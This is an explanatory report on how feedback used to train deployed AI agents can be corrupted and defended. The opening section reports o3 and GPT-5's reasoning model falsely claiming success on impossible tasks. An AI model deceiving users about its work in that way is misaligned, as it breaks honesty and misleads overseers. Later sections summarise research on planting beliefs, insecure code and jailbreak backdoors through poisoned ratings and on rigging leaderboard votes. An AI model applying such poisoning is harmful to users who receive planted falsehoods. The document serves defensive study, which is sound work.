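Developers can also reward honest admissions in cases where they already know the truth. While training GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI made some tasks partly or entirely impossible, for example by disabling a browsing tool or removing an image the user had asked about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. Because OpenAI had created the obstacles, it could recognise a false claim of success whatever the model wrote in its reasoning.

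| Test | Deceptive answers from o3 | Deceptive answers from GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The two models differed in many other ways, so the honesty training may not explain all of the improvement. The tests also resembled the training tasks, and a model could learn to admit failure when an image is missing or a tool is broken without becoming more honest about unfamiliar obstacles.

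## Deliberate manipulation of feedback by people

Anyone who can rate a deployed agent can also rate it dishonestly. A saboteur may want the agent to become useless or unsafe. A company may want it to recommend a product, and a propagandist may want it to repeat a false claim. Other people mean no harm but exaggerate their preferences to move an agent shared by millions closer to their taste. They will stop if exaggerating no longer benefits them, but developers have to keep saboteurs out or outweigh their ratings.

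### Planting a belief with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a few hundred votes can change what a small model tells all its users. The simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers, but could not edit the answers or access the training system. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 malicious ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

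They then asked the model questions with two possible answers. It chose a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%, and fake financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%. The first result is close to the 50% that guessing would give, so it suggests confusion more than firm belief. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

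Answers to open questions were much harder to influence. The model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of the ratings were malicious. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With only 200 malicious ratings, the model used the unsafe pattern in 60% of its programs. The model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to change which version it produced more often. Planting a product recommendation is probably more like planting insecure code than planting facts about the invented animal.

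The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Ordinary users rarely ask about the attacker's subject, so their ratings do little to counteract the malicious ones. Hillel and colleagues did not test whether this holds among millions of ratings.

Most of these experiments used KTO, which trains the agent directly on ratings. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses comparisons, the effect was much smaller, at about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones.

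### Sabotaging a reward model

A separate reward model may give some protection against manipulated feedback. An early study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), examined an attack by an annotator who wanted the agent to obey harmful requests whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. Poisoning as little as 0.5% of the annotations corrupted the reward model, but the agent itself learned the behaviour only at higher rates, which the paper considers probably impractical.

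A developer who tested only the agent could miss damage to the reward model. Refitting the reward model on all past judgements helps against overoptimisation, but it also keeps a saboteur's votes in the training data for later rounds.

An attacker who can only reverse existing preference labels has less control than one who can change numerical rewards because, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains, the effect of a reversed label on the trained agent is less direct and harder to predict. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when rewards come from fixed, checkable rules, there are no preference labels to corrupt. This protects a coding agent trained on hidden tests, but not one trained on whether users liked its code.

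### Rigged votes on public rankings

In public rankings such as Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The rankings combine these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models also use. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so developers have a reason to cheat.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks using 1.7 million real votes. Software could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 dishonest votes, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts because the target rarely appeared. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) reduced this effort by also voting on pairs that did not include the target. Those votes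 change its rivals' scores, and a few hundred of them could improve the target's rank.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, used about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total could move many models up two or three places, and 10% could move some models up as many as 20. An attacker could also vote honestly but ask only the kinds of question that suit one model. Prompts in Hungarian, for example, moved one model from 33rd place to 18th.

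The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the ranking. At 2%, a ranking with 5 million votes would require 100,000. This differs from the result for planted beliefs, probably because all the votes in a ranking concern the same list of models, so honest votes counteract the manipulative ones.

None of these studies reports a real attack on the training of a deployed assistant. Hillel and colleagues warned major developers about the weakness they had found and noted that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. Chatbot Arena stated in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. The rigging studies all used copies of old votes.

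### Exaggerating a sincere preference

Suppose ten users share an agent with one adjustable setting, such as how detailed its answers are. Nine want a setting of 5 and one wants 8. If everyone reports honestly and the developer averages the reports, the setting is (9 × 5 + 8)/10 = 5.3. The tenth user can get 8 by reporting 35, because (45 + 35)/10 = 8. If the developer uses the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, the setting stays at 5 whatever the tenth user reports.

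| Rule | Setting if everyone is honest | Setting if the tenth user exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.3 | 8 |
| Average, with reports limited to 0–10 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |

People can also exaggerate their preferences when comparing answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference for detailed answers, a margin of 0.4, would choose them about 60% of the time. If that person instead chooses detailed answers 95% of the time, the margin appears to be 2.9. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary RLHF responds to this reported intensity, which makes it open to manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that annotators answer strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers.

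### Rules that make honesty pay

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof. In one of its examples, given here with invented labels, one user values only speed and another values only accuracy. A balanced answer scores ½ on each quality, while a hasty one scores ¾ on speed and 0 on accuracy. With honest reports, the balanced answer wins with a total of 1 against ¾. If the first user pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like speed, the balanced answer's total falls to ½ and the hasty answer wins. The first user gains ¼ and the second loses ½.

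They also prove that requiring strategyproofness can greatly reduce average utility. With *k* people and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best achievable average utility. The proof uses the classic theorem that every strategyproof voting rule either always follows one particular person or only ever chooses between two fixed options.

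The median avoids this limit because the setting has a simple structure, in which each person has a favourite value and likes other values less the further away they are. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to reward models. They estimate each person's reward parameters separately and take the median of each parameter. They then choose the agent that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

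$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss of average utility}\lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons from each person, and $\kappa$ and $\kappa^*$ are smaller when those comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well. Quadrupling *n* halves the most that anyone can gain by lying. But if the number of people doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the last term the same. That is a lot to ask of users who seldom rate anything.

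The method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the agent can vary each feature independently. In real answers the features are often linked, since more detail usually means more length. The first term in the loss relies on the median approaching the average as more people take part. But if a tenth of all users want 8 and the rest want 5, the median stays at 5 and the average at 5.3, however many people there are.

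### Limiting each person's influence

A limit on reports is much simpler than a strategyproof rule, and in the table above it reduces the tenth user's gain from 2.7 to 0.2. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) explains why a median may also need a limit. If five people want 2 and five want 8, an eleventh person can put the median anywhere from 2 to 8. When an agent has many settings, developers can use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) shows that a colluding minority can't move it arbitrarily far, but that people can still gain by misreporting.

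A limit per account works only if attackers can't easily open more accounts. If Chatbot Arena allowed 100 prompts per account, the attack that needed 206,000 prompts would require 2,060 accounts. Logins, rate limits and tests that block automated voting make attacks harder. They also inconvenience honest users, some of whom may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Developers can also limit the damage by giving votes a smaller role in training, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta for other reasons.

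### Learning whom to trust

Developers can also give more weight to people whose feedback seems reliable. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting unvetted users' comparisons by estimated quality. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each person *k* together with the reward model $R$. The predicted chance that this person prefers run $i$ to run $j$ is

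$$P_k(i\succ j)=\sigma\!\left(\alpha_k\,(R_i-R_j)\right)$$

The trust value rises for people who agree with the reward model and moves towards zero for those who answer at random. It becomes negative for people who consistently disagree, and the method then treats their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. In simulations with three reliable judges and one hostile one, the method learned the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable judge and three hostile ones, it learned the reverse every time. Both results are possible because changing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions the same, and the majority of judges determines which result training finds.

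This method risks misinterpreting the votes of people who sincerely disagree with the majority. If most users like long answers and one consistently prefers short ones, the method could count that user's votes as support for long answers. An attacker could also earn trust by voting sensibly on most subjects and dishonestly on one.

### Fitting a reward model to corrupted labels

Other methods need no information about who voted. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let the reward model treat a small number of labels as outliers, with almost no extra computation. They prove that the method recovers the true reward as data accumulates, provided that the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset, a condition that a steady 1% of bad labels would break. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with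 Human Feedback* (2024) instead assumes that a fixed share of labels is corrupt, sets aside that share of the comparisons, and fits the model to those it can explain best.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify the bad labels. If an attacker can reverse at most *K* of *N* comparisons, they remove the *K* whose reversal would change training most. The remaining error in each training update is then at most

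$$B+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where *B* is the error from discarding honest data and $\delta$ is the largest effect that reversing any remaining comparison could have. In their main test, the attacker reversed 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons. When the attacker chose the most influential ones, removal cut the distance from a cleanly trained agent from 0.155 to 0.018, measured by KL divergence. Against an attack aimed at a particular behaviour, it improved on a simple penalty for drifting from the starting model by only 9.3%.

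The defence discarded 30% of the data. Developers also have to guess *K*. Guessing too low voids the guarantee, while guessing too high discards more honest judgements. With smaller attacks, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The theory and main tests use a simple model with fixed text features, so the figures may not apply to a large language model.

### Reviewing sudden changes before release

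Developers can look for unusual patterns in the feedback before they train on it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a 400% jump in five-star ratings for one tool, all from one region. A reviewer could then check whether the tool had improved or the ratings came from linked accounts. If the feedback supports a factual claim, such as that a certain animal exists, the reviewer can check the claim itself, because votes can't make it true.

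Review takes time, which is a problem for a loop that updates every five hours. Attackers can also spread their votes over weeks or imitate ordinary users. In the Chatbot Arena simulations, the monitor detected attackers who voted at random on pairs without their target, but missed those who followed the published ranking on those pairs. Publishing a slightly wrong ranking exposed these attackers too, but it also misleads everyone else who reads it.

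### Coordinated attackers and sincere minorities

Suppose 900 people want a setting of 5 and 100 report 8. The 100 could be fake accounts run by one company, or blind users who need more detailed descriptions. The reports would be identical in either case, so a rule that uses only the reports must treat both groups alike. The median is 5 with or without the 100 reports, trimming may remove them as outliers, and trust weighting may even reverse them.

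*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) identifies such differences between honest users as the main obstacle to resisting corrupted data. An honest majority is enough when users are alike and each supplies plenty of data, but real users differ. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) examines methods that help minorities by giving extra weight to examples that are hard for a classifier to learn. It proves that, under certain conditions, corrupted examples are even harder to learn, so these methods strengthen the attack.

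Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts, for instance by language, and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian prompts can't dominate a ranking. This would also give small languages more weight than they have now, but an attacker might then need only a few votes to control the results in a small group. Another of their defences gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With it, the largest gain from adding copies of other models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

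Developers can avoid part of the conflict by fitting separate reward models to groups or individuals, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes. The user who wants 8 could then have 8 without affecting anyone else, and would have no reason to exaggerate. But separate models need more data from each person, and some questions still need a common answer, such as which requests the agent should refuse.

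*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) keeps a shared agent but gives each group influence in proportion to its size. It limits how much a group can gain by misreporting but does not eliminate the incentive. In the example above, the agent might use a setting of 8 about a tenth of the time. A hundred fake accounts would get the same share, so developers would still need evidence beyond the votes themselves that the accounts belong to different people.
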